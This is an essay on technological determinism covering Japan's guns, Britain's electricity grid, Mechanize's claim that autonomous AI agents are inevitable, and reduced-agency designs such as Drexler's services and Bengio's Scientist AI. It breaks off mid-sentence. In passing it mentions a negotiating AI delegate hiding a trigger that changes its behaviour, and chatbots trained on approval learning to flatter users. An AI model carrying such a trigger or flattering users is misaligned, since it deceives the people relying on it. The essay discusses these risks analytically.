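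Dafoe thinks many claims of this kind are overstated, because the path people took often had a better balance of benefits and drawbacks anyway, so a different early choice would not have lasted. This is Dafoe's general answer to people who argue that electric cars could have succeeded much earlier with more investment. A similar argument applies to timing in AI research. The main method for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful. Even if it hadn't, somebody would probably have found it soon after computing became cheap, because any doctoral student could then run the experiments. If Dafoe is right, early choices have their most lasting effects where the alternatives are about equally good, as with the two frequencies.

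### Competition as the link

Dafoe noticed that scholars' methods tend to predict their conclusions. Those who study meetings, letters and prototypes usually find that individuals mattered, and those who compare centuries usually find that technological change has a direction. Some constructivists explain this by saying that the second group works too far from the data. Dafoe instead compares both groups to scientists studying water. Some show that wind makes ripples, and others show that stones make splashes. Another finds that water levels all over the world follow the position of the Moon, but can't say why. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because they can't see the Moon moving water, although the person who found it should still explain the mechanism.

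The mechanism Dafoe offers is military and economic competition. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter. Dafoe agrees, but adds that it is "military–economic competition that forces us through". The argument has four steps:

1. A new technology gives the groups that use it more wealth or more military power.
2. At least one group adopts it.
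3. Groups need resources that their rivals can take from them, through trade or by force.
4. Groups that refuse the technology must therefore adopt it in the end, or lose resources to those that did.

Widespread reluctance to adopt a technology may change little, because only one group has to adopt it. But the argument does not apply to every invention. A new style of painting makes nobody much richer or stronger, so step 1 fails. Step 3 depends on how close the rivals are, and "in the end" in step 4 could mean two centuries. Dafoe places a further test above military and economic competition, because a society can defeat all its neighbours and still ruin the environment it depends on.

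Close study can easily miss this mechanism, because wars are rare in the daily life that constructivists examine and people act on threats before they arrive. For example, a minister may reform the army after imagining a defeat, and a historian reading the minister's papers will find an ideology of national greatness but no record of an invasion.

The theory is hard to test because hardly any evidence could refute it if every peacetime reform can count as a response to an imagined war. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, doubts that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, chooses its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but says that warnings about falling behind an adversary can still push governments into reform. A better test is a society that developed independently for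 a long time and then met its rivals.

### Japan before and after Perry

Dafoe's test case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 until the 1860s. Guns had spread quickly in the civil wars before the shoguns took power. Galindo García (2026) recounts in *Tools and regalia* that Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese matchlocks by 1545, two years after the guns are traditionally said to have arrived. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30% of Japan's forces in Korea.

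The Tokugawa victory ended the wars. From 1607 the new government brought gun-making under its control and paid smiths a stipend whether or not they made guns. In the 1630s it cut off most contact with foreigners. Yearly output at Sakai, a major centre, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 around 1700, or fewer than 50 by another count Galindo García gives.

Dafoe writes that Japan "uninvented" firearms and lost the technology. Noel Perrin gave much the same account in a popular 1979 book, but historians of Japan reject it. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects their evidence. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. Farmers used them mostly against boar, deer and other pests. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000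 guns in circulation nationwide.

Japanese guns largely stopped improving, though. From 1643 the Japanese knew of flintlocks, which were more advanced than their matchlocks, but they never adopted them widely. Warriors turned shooting into a refined martial art and carried decorated guns in processions.

This correction is compatible with Dafoe's theory and even somewhat supports it. Guns spread within decades while warlords were fighting one another, but gun design did not advance for two centuries after one ruler had stopped the fighting. Better guns would still have been an advantage in any war, but the rivalry that made the advantage matter had ended. The correction counts more against the idea that a community chose a different way of life, because the restrictions were largely a government's way of keeping weapons from lords it distrusted.

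Some Japanese saw the danger coming. Aizawa Seishisai urged the adoption of foreign weapons in 1825, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan judged the coastal defences of Edo, now Tokyo, to be poor. By 1845 Fujita Tōko was recommending a temporary opening to trade, to avoid the fate of China, which Britain had recently defeated. The warnings had little effect because the shogunate was short of money and could not let the regional lords rearm without risking its own position.

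In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with four warships, two of them steamers that could move against the wind. He displayed their firepower, demanded that Japan open to foreigners and promised to return with more ships. When he returned with a larger fleet early in 1854, the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports. The Japanese then fought for well over a decade about how to respond. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the shogunate's opponents took power in the emperor's name, and they sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of much of Asia.

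China faced similar pressure. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025), which compares the two countries, describes nineteenth-century China as large, populous and wealthy, yet fundamental economic reform came about three decades later there than in Japan. Competition may put a government that doesn't respond at a disadvantage, but it doesn't determine when or how well the government responds.

### The British electricity grid

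Dafoe takes another case from Hughes. Britain began with small power stations under local control, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy, and kept them until a crisis made them too costly. In the interview, Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but the national grid was already running by 1933, after the First World War had exposed the weaknesses of the old system.

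Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built* describes how Britain connected its separate electricity systems. London in 1918 had 50 systems running at ten frequencies and 24 voltages, so an iron bought for one might not work on another. During the war, coal prices more than doubled, and demand for electricity grew more in four years than it had in the previous 32. Parliamentary reports then recommended something close to nationalisation. MPs thought this too radical and in 1919 created regional authorities that could persuade but not compel suppliers to connect their systems. Few suppliers saw a reason to cooperate. By 1925, an official inquiry found that only about 50 of 438 power stations were of a suitable size and efficiency. Parliament then set up a Central Electricity Board, which built more than 4,000 miles of transmission lines. The Board ran them as separate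 regional grids until one night in October 1937, when rebellious engineers connected them all as an experiment.

National law shaped the old system as well as local democracy. Under laws that Parliament passed between 1882 and 1909, a council could buy out a private electricity company at book value after 42 years, which gave investors little reason to build anything large. Historians also disagree about what the grid was for. *Security of Supply* (Coleman 2019) argues that governments cared more about keeping factories running through air raids, strikes, sabotage and accidents than about efficiency. This only partly supports the military side of Dafoe's mechanism, because some of these threats, such as coal strikes, did not come from competition between states.

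Other countries also built larger systems but organised them differently. Germany's government pushed for connections between regions, and the Ruhr had a mix of public and private suppliers. In the United States, eight holding companies controlled three-quarters of private generation by 1932. Britain put a public board in charge of private and municipal power stations, nationalised the industry after the Second World War and privatised it around 1990. Competition seems to have narrowed the engineering choices much more than the political ones.

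### What a growth gap does

The pressure to adopt a technology builds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that two economies start at the same size, but one adopts a technology and grows by 5% a year while the other refuses it and grows by 2%. After t years, the first is larger by a factor of (1.05 / 1.02)^t.

| Years | Adopter (start = 1) | Refuser (start = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
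| 30 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

The refuser's economy still grows, reaching 2.7 times its original size after 50 years. If it had no neighbours, its people might be quite content. But if the adopter is a rival that spends 3% of its output on its armed forces, the refuser has to spend about 7% of its own output to match it after 30 years, and nearly 13% after 50. If the adopter is a trusted ally, the refuser doesn't need to match it.

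The size of the gap in growth rates matters just as much. If the adopter grows at 2.5% a year and the non-adopter at 2%, the adopter's economy is only about 28% larger after 50 years, a difference that many countries could tolerate for generations.

Both countries could also agree not to use the technology, but one of them might adopt it in secret. The more powerful the technology is, the sooner inspectors have to notice. If they take five years, a cheating country growing at 5% a year will have pulled ahead by about 16%, and the other can abandon the agreement without having lost much. If the technology raised growth to 20% a year, the cheating country's economy would by then be more than twice as large as the other's.

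In these sums, the refuser never changes its mind. But latecomers can often grow quickly because they can copy methods that the leaders had to invent, as Japan did after 1868. Refusing may then only delay adoption, which does little harm if the refuser can still catch up but a lot of harm if a rival uses its lead to prevent that.

### When choice is wide and when it is narrow

People seem to have the most freedom to choose features of a technology that barely affect wealth or power. Japan could keep two electrical frequencies, and Britain could change who owned its power stations. People have much less freedom when a technology gives a large advantage and a rival is near. Wiblin points out that Japan could fall behind because the sea protected it, and that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had that protection.

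A common authority can also give rivals more choice. The shogunate could hold back an arms race among the lords because it could punish them. No one can punish the great powers in that way, so agreements between them depend more on inspection and self-interest. Some restraint is possible even without a treaty. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would use guns against the other, which both mostly kept. Lords who broke it risked losing their legitimacy, and the government could punish either side harshly.

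Because technologies gain momentum, Dafoe recommends asking at the start of any large investment in new infrastructure whether it will make a later change of course harder. Individuals may also have more influence at some moments than at others. Dafoe defends a form of determinism, but he went to work at DeepMind partly because he believed that, in a crisis, a lot depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. The two views are consistent, since competition can make a technology's spread nearly certain and still leave open who controls it, what rules apply to it and how many people it harms as it spreads.

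### When the technology itself acts

Wiblin remarks in the interview that technology, "at least so far", has no agency, and that people carry out all the actions. AI agents make this less certain, but Dafoe's mechanism requires only that groups using a technology gain resources at the expense of those that don't. If one company's agents can compare suppliers in a minute and another company's staff need a week, the second company has a competitive reason to adopt agents too.

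AI agents are a bigger problem for constructivists, whose best evidence is that a historian who looks closely enough always finds people making decisions. A historian of a software project in 2026 might find that an AI agent chose between two designs and that no person ever considered the alternative. The historian would still find records of people choosing the agent, its task and its permissions, but those decisions would be less directly connected to the result.

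The theory would need revising if AI systems held resources and pursued their own ends. They would then be competitors too, and persuading every human group to give up AI might no longer be enough. A shogun could pay gunsmiths to stop work without having to consider what the guns would do on their own. For now, agents mostly work for companies, governments and individuals, so it still makes sense to treat those groups as the competitors.

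Agents could also change how much choice competitors have. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs that each followed sensible rules drove American share prices down within minutes, until emergency safeguards paused trading. Exchanges could stop trading because traders depended on them, but no institution could pause a fast-moving conflict between states in the same way.

However, AI might make agreements easier. Dafoe imagines two rivals each placing an AI delegate in a sealed system that releases only a proposed deal or a notice that there is none. Neither side would have to reveal its secrets to the other. But a delegate could contain a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and neither side would want its own delegate inspected, so the rivals would need some other reason to trust the result.

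## Whether fully autonomous AI agents are inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded the start-up Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that companies will inevitably build AI agents that replace workers. They say developers only seem to have a choice between building these agents and building tools that assist workers, because if one company declines to build the agents, another will. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop.

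Stripped down, the essay consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, each soon after the discoveries it depends on.
2. Societies cannot forgo a technology that gives its users large, quick advantages they can't get any other way.
3. AI agents that replace workers will outcompete AI tools that assist them in virtually every job.
4. Full automation, the replacement of human labour by machines in virtually all jobs, will therefore come, and people can affect only when.

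The claim that inventions arrive in a fixed order matters less now than it did in 2025. Agents that can finish some week-long tasks already exist, so predicting their invention no longer requires historical examples like the telephone. It matters more whether societies could hold such agents back, and whether the agents will replace workers or work under them. A programmer who supervises a coding agent still has a job, so autonomous agents could be inevitable even if full automation is not.

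Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models learn to do jobs by trial and error, and sells them to the leading AI labs, according to its job advert *Senior Software Engineer*. The founders' launch statement, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), puts the potential market at the wages of every worker in the world, about $60 trillion a year. The October essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. In August 2026, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reported talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Besiroglu and more than a dozen of the company's engineers have since moved to Google DeepMind, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

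None of this makes the argument wrong. Its most detailed critic, Luke Drago, has an interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. In *Technocalvinism*, he accuses the Mechanize founders of treating technology as Calvin treated salvation, as something settled in advance for which nobody can be blamed.

### Whether inventions come in a fixed order

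The first kind of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones at the same patent office. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that such multiple discoveries were normal and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

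Merton collected 261 examples of independent discovery, and an earlier survey had found 150. But these lists can't show how common independent discovery is, because they leave out discoveries that only one team made. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) describes a better measurement by Hill and Stein. Biologists who work out the structure of a protein almost always deposit it in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish. This let Hill and Stein see when two teams had been working on the same protein, which they found had happened for 2.9% of proteins. For inventions, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) reports Clancy's tentative estimate that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade.

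According to Brooke, Merton explained low figures like these by arguing that most discoveries made by one scientist would have been made by others too if the first hadn't announced it. On his account, scientists race for priority because they know that others are close, and the losers stop when they hear the news. Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, nearly published natural selection before Darwin did.

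A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that without the first team, someone else would have made the discovery after T years on average, with the same chance in every month. If rivals hear the news after w years and then give up, the share of discoveries that more than one team makes is:

share = 1 − e^(−w/T)

If the protein share is 2.9% and news takes three months to spread, T, the delay from losing the first team, is about eight and a half years. If news takes a year, T is 34 years. In either case, the low rate of duplication does not mean that the discovery would never have happened without that team.

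Simultaneous inventors are also less independent than they look. Hall and Héroult never met before their discovery, but they had learned the same chemistry. Measure for Measure argues that researchers in general share background knowledge even when they work separately, so their agreement does not rule out other branches that nobody has explored.

Societies that had no contact with each other are better evidence, and Barnett and colleagues use the example of the Aztecs and the Spanish. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the two peoples' ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, monarchs, hereditary nobles and tax officials. Kevin Kelly had used the same kind of evidence in The Technium, adding that technologies on different continents tended to appear in the same order.

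Drago replies that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but put it only on toys. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago doubts this because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs instead of using carts. Other inventions disappeared. In the second century BC, the Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody matched its complexity until about the fourteenth century AD.

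A defender of the theory could say that wheels were little use on steep paths without oxen, so the Aztecs gave up little by not using them. That is plausible, but it means the order of inventions depends on local conditions, which is a weaker claim than that the order is fixed. Drago also points out that if "eventually" can mean any length of time, no delay could count against the theory. A larger problem with the comparison between Mexico and Spain is that a gap that counts as a detail in the history of technology decided who ruled Mexico. The two societies had many of the same kinds of institutions, but Spain was far ahead in ships, steel and guns, and it conquered the Aztec capital within about two years.

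The time between a technology becoming possible and someone building it also varies a lot. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, took much longer. Its scientific and technical components had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, cited in an excerpt from Potter on (Roughly) Daily. A likely reason is that by 2020 several rich companies were already looking for ways to use more computing power, whereas few people had been trying to build a maser.

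Clancy takes a middle position in Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, hypothesizing that a different history would change the timing, sequence and details of technologies but produce broadly similar kinds. Clancy's reasons are that useful technologies may be a small part of what is possible, many routes may lead to the same laws of nature, and inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution cannot. If the hypothesis is correct, Barnett and colleagues are mostly right about which technologies appear but wrong about the order.

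### Whether societies can refuse a powerful technology

The second premise is limited to technologies without ready substitutes. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but say this was easy because coal, gas and dams also make electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop them. The paper also cites Catholic monarchs, whose censorship of printing failed to stop Protestantism; British bans on exporting machinery, which smugglers evaded; and American controls on encryption. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read protected messages. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

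The premise rests on military and economic competition, which Dafoe had already described. The cases differ in what they show about this competition. No great power has given up nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them, and many more could build them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues could answer that many countries without the bomb rely on an ally that has it. This is mostly right, and it limits what the case can prove for or against the premise. States failed to prevent nuclear weapons but had a good deal of control over how many governments held them and what those governments did with them.

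Encryption is a good comparison for only some parts of AI. An encryption program is short enough to print in a book, which is how one developer legally exported his code from the United States. A trained AI model is similar once released, since anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. But training a new leading model requires large data centres and scarce chips, which are much easier for a government to find.

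Barnett and colleagues call human cloning a genuine counterexample. They argue that we can learn little from it, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. Their point about incentives is fair, because a government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait at least twenty years for the clone to grow up and do research. But it also means that cloning doesn't support the premise. Cloning remains a case in which most of the world held back from something that scientists could probably have developed.

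Drago's main complaint is that the premise is unfalsifiable. If a society gives up a technology, a determinist can always say afterwards that the advantage was too small, too slow or too easy to replace. Judging the advantage beforehand makes the premise falsifiable, but few past technologies meet all its conditions. Nuclear weapons may be the only modern one that clearly does, so there are few cases from which to derive a law of history.

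The exception for substitutes also makes the second premise depend on the third. If AI tools that assist workers did nearly as well as agents that replace them, the tools would be a substitute for the agents, and by Barnett and colleagues' reasoning societies could restrict the agents fairly easily.

Drago adds cases in which people redirected technology. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, but governments subsidised them to limit global warming. Manufacturers learned to cut costs as they sold more equipment, and solar and wind now compete with fossil fuels on price. The Apollo programme pursued a goal that no company would have paid for, and it created an early market for integrated circuits. Drago thinks that AI arrived early because of choices that did not maximise profit, including Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language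 models.

Apollo and the transformer are weak evidence against Barnett and colleagues, because they agree that people can speed a technology up. Solar power is stronger evidence, because if people can hasten one technology without hastening its rival, they can change which comes first. Differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, is based on this idea. The best reply is that solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so a country that switched lost little ground to its competitors, whereas using a slower or less capable AI system might put its users at a much greater disadvantage.

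Another objection is that the historical record comes from societies that were bad at acting together, and societies may be getting better at it. Medieval kingdoms could not inspect one another's workshops or agree on rules for the whole world. Modern states have treaties, satellites and scientific advisers, and AI might help them forecast dangers and negotiate. A civilisation that could act together would be able to refuse technologies that earlier societies could not.

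Even if the long-run trend is real, it might take a century to produce institutions that can hold back a technology every major power wants, and agents are improving by the month. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that societies can never forgo such a technology than against a forecast for the next twenty years. AI developers have at least discussed this kind of coordination. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic proposed a mechanism in June 2026 to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown, though the article expresses doubt that much will come of it.

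### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the third premise with two ways to clean a room. One can give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, or build a robot that does the whole job. Someone still has to be in the room however good the equipment is, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

With the first method, the person's share of the work limits output. If a room takes an hour to clean and equipment can do all but six minutes of the work, one person can clean at most ten rooms an hour. Faster equipment doesn't raise that limit, because each room still needs six minutes of the person's time. A method that doesn't need a person doesn't have this limit.

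What a customer pays also depends on mistakes. Suppose those six minutes cost £2 in wages, while the robot costs £1 a room but breaks something worth £200 in one room out of a hundred. The robot then costs an average of £3 a room, and the cleaner is cheaper until breakages fall below one room in two hundred. (This ignores the cost of the equipment and assumes the cleaner breaks almost nothing.) Where mistakes are serious, as in surgery or air traffic control, workers assisted by AI could stay competitive long after a machine can do the whole job on most days. This is consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect AI to assist workers in the short run and replace them only later.

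Drago argues that tools could keep up with agents because there are more individuals who want help with their work than companies that want to replace staff. Tool developers would therefore get feedback from more customers and could improve their products faster. Drago admits that this advantage would shrink if automation left those individuals without money to spend. The argument also relied partly on agents' poor performance in late 2025, when tools were clearly more useful. Agents have improved a great deal since then, though they still fail at much ordinary office work. Designs with less agency may still be good enough for many purposes.

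An argument about productivity isn't enough to show that AI agents will take over "virtually every job". Some parents will pay extra for a childminder simply because she is human, and a law can require a human judge. Such preferences and laws could protect certain jobs indefinitely, but probably not most of them, since many are like reconciling a bank's accounts, where customers rarely know or care who did the work.

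The premise also leaves out an arrangement many programmers now use, in which an agent does most of the task while a person assigns it, checks the work and can stop the agent. Competition will put pressure on employers to cut the checking, because it is the slow part. How far they can cut it depends on how often the agent is wrong and who bears the losses when it is.

### Decisive moments and different paths

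Even if all three premises were true, it would not follow that people can affect only the timing. Barnett and colleagues say that the course of civilisation is already fixed "to a first approximation". The history of nuclear weapons is a good test of that claim, because the weapons existed regardless of what anyone wanted, and a few people still made an enormous difference.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. A satellite had malfunctioned. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, refused to agree. Nobody knows whether a different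 decision would have started a war in either case. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted an attack with only five missiles, and accounts of what happened on the submarine differ.

These cases do not refute any of the three premises, since neither man affected whether nuclear weapons existed. A determinist could add that the survivors of a nuclear war would eventually have rebuilt industry and invented computers again. Even if they did, a theory that counts such a war as a delay explains very little about the things people care about most. Petrov and Arkhipov are better evidence that individuals can prevent a disaster than that they can choose a long-run future, because both men faced a clear danger and had an obvious way to avoid it.

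The same invention can also have different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed less there than in Europe. A Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters, and carved wooden blocks already worked well, while a European printer needed only a few dozen letters. A determinist can reply that printing technology has since converged, because a computer prints Chinese as easily as Latin, but in the intervening centuries cheap printing had already helped to spread literacy and the Reformation in Europe.

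In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of determinism but objects to the claim that only the date of a technology's arrival is open. Keller thinks that a society's way of producing things largely shapes its politics and customs. For instance, growing rice requires farmers to share irrigation, while a family can grow wheat on its own. This is determinism about what technology does to society, whereas Barnett and colleagues mainly defend determinism about which technologies arrive. One can accept both, as Keller nearly does, and still think that more than the date is open.

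Keller's example is the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern so much of the world for ever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. The Americans fought a war and wrote strong protection for free speech into their constitution. Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully. In India, independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The way each country became independent has affected it for generations.

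Keller also responds to the image of the stream by pointing out that much of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers rather than at the bottom of the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Keller compares this water to the Amish, who still refuse many modern technologies. Barnett and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the Amish can live as they do because the United States defends them. Their survival shows that a small group can opt out under the protection of a power that has not. The point about independence is much harder to answer, because it does not require anyone to opt out.

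### Four things that might be fixed

Calling a technology inevitable can mean that it will arrive, arrive at a certain time, take a certain form, or benefit certain people. The main cases look quite different once these meanings are separated. The entries below are judgements, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Case | Whether it arrived | When | In what form | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
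| Telephone | Would have come without Bell | Two filings on one day | Almost identical designs | Bell's company, after a long legal fight |
| Movable type | In both China and Europe | About 400 years apart | Thousands of characters, or a few dozen letters | Mostly Europeans, for centuries |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, despite the danger | 1945, after a wartime rush | Similar basic designs | The United States first; nine countries now |
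| Strong encryption | Yes, despite controls | Slightly delayed for the public | Without the Clipper Chip's official access | Almost anyone with a computer |
| Human cloning | Not so far | At least a generation's delay | Unknown | Nobody yet |

The telephone is about as good a case for inevitability as history offers, but even there, who would control it was not inevitable. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reproduces Potter's account of the dispute between Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention. The dispute cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879. A different ruling would have changed who controlled American telephones without changing the telephone much.

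The form of an invention can vary too. Some "paper twins", articles that report the same discovery at the same time, are much more alike than others, according to research described by INSEAD Knowledge. For AI agents, form includes whether a person can interrupt them, whether they keep records that others can inspect, and whether they need permission to spend money. The fact that Hall and Héroult both found a way to make aluminium is not evidence about which of these features AI agents will have.

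Most of the evidence that Barnett and colleagues offer therefore concerns the first column. It gives good reason to expect that someone will build highly capable agents if they are possible, and weaker reason to expect that this will happen soon after they become possible. On form, they mainly argue that customers will choose whatever costs least, which applies to agents only to the extent that supervision is expensive and mistakes are cheap. On who benefits, the essay forecasts abundance and medical cures with hardly any argument. Keller, who thinks technology shapes politics, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that a government has less reason to treat its citizens well if it doesn't need their labour.

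Mechanize's own history is a small example of the same difference. Google was reportedly willing to discuss paying more than $1.5 billion for the company's technology and some of its roughly 35 employees. That is over $40 million for each person at the company. It is hard to see why Google would consider paying so much if it made no difference who did the work or when. The move probably matters a good deal for whether Google catches up with its competitors in coding, but very little for whether coding agents exist.

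### What a delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology but treat this as a small concession. How small it is depends on what people do with the time. In the simplest case, waiting a year costs C, in cures and income that arrive a year late. If preparation during that year lowers the probability of a disaster by r, and the disaster would cost D, the delay is worth it when:

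r × D > C

If the disaster would cancel out 500 years of the benefits, a delay is worthwhile only if preparation lowers the disaster's probability by more than 0.2 percentage points a year. Without preparation, r is zero and the delay only does harm. Even with preparation, r will probably shrink as people finish the easiest work, so the same reasoning that supports a delay of three years may count against one of thirty. Anyone who thinks full automation would be bad even without a disaster would put C much lower, perhaps below zero.

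Waiting does harm. Keller, who wants a more careful transition, writes about the children who will die if progress slows, and expects many people to die because of campaigns against self-driving cars. A delay in one country can also make r negative if it lets a less careful rival get ahead, so the second premise still matters for people who only want to slow progress. A short delay shared by the main competitors may be possible even where giving up the technology is not.

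The precedents give more reason to hope that AI agents can be delayed than that the extra time would be used well. The world has held back from human cloning for about a generation. Barnett and colleagues regard that as too short to prove much, but thirty years would be a very long time to prepare for AI agents. Tokugawa Japan, however, made little use of its decades of warning before Perry arrived.

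The timing of a delay also matters. Some preparation, such as writing liability laws, can start before anyone has built the system. Other work, such as finding an agent's weaknesses, is hard to do until the agent exists. A pause between building a system and releasing it allows both. Dispatches reports that in April 2026 Anthropic postponed the general release of its Mythos model because the model was skilled at hacking, and first gave it to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could develop and share defences. Dispatches questions whether those companies deserved that trust, but this objection concerns who benefits from a delay rather than whether one was possible.

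## Whether AI can be useful with less than full agency

Barnett and colleagues compare agents, which replace workers, with tools, which assist them, but many designs lie between the two. An AI system can do part of what an agent does while people or other software do the rest. If such systems were useful enough, societies could restrict full agents and use these systems instead.

### Dividing agency into parts

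The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt divides agency into four features: having goals, understanding the situation, planning and being able to act. A person usually has all four, but organisations often split them between people. For example, a company's board makes plans that other people carry out. Similarly, a doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which are the patient's.

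Suppose an older woman stops taking her blood-pressure tablets. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, point out that neither a reminder nor a robot that brings the tablets would reveal whether someone like her forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided to refuse. A divided system could work like this:

1. A pillbox records the missed doses, and a diagnostic model estimates that side effects are the likeliest cause.
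2. The woman says she would accept a slightly higher risk of a stroke if she could stop feeling dizzy.
3. A planning model lists the options, such as a lower dose or a different drug, with the probable effects of each.
4. She and her doctor choose one, and the doctor writes the prescription.

Neither model is a full agent, although the whole arrangement pursues a goal. The hospital can test the diagnostic model on past cases without worrying about what it would do if it could prescribe drugs. But the process takes longer, and information can get lost between the parts. For example, the planning model might not receive the information that the woman lives alone and could fall.

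A planner without goals of its own seems possible in principle, just as a locksmith can work out how to break into a house without wanting to do it. But Cotton-Barratt allows that developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals, or may deliberately bias it. A drug company could build a planning model that leaves a cheap rival drug off its list, so a user would choose freely, but only from the options the company wanted considered.

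### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing AI by task as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as one agent that keeps improving itself. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One of the services is developing new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system having broad goals in the world.

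According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, Drexler also expected narrow systems to win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler did not think this made agents harmless. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". In his later "open agency" model, which resembles a well-run organisation, some AIs propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose between them. The work proceeds in small steps that people can monitor.

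The prediction about narrow systems has held up poorly, since one general model now translates documents, writes software and answers medical questions. The prediction about bounded tasks has held up better, as in Anthropic's thousand-agent proof. But each of those agents was general-purpose and together they pursued a single goal, so dividing work into bounded tasks does not stop the whole system from acting as an agent.

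### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build AI that is highly intelligent but has no goals. He launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to do this in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In LawZero's account, agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). Its proposed "Scientist AI" would have as much intelligence as possible, but little goal-directedness and few affordances.

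*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal argument for its safety. The core of the design is a Predictor that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

The training data records human writing as claims that people made. If a company has declared its product safe, the data records that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe. The Predictor should thus learn to explain why people say things instead of learning to talk like them, since imitating them could mean picking up their drives as well.

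The other, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, is that developers never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what its answers cause in the world. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, so its training doesn't reward it for influencing anyone.

Any actions come from separate software, which people can inspect and which asks the Predictor about possible harm before it does anything. Let p₁ be the estimated probability of harm if the system goes ahead and p₀ the probability if it holds back. The system holds back when

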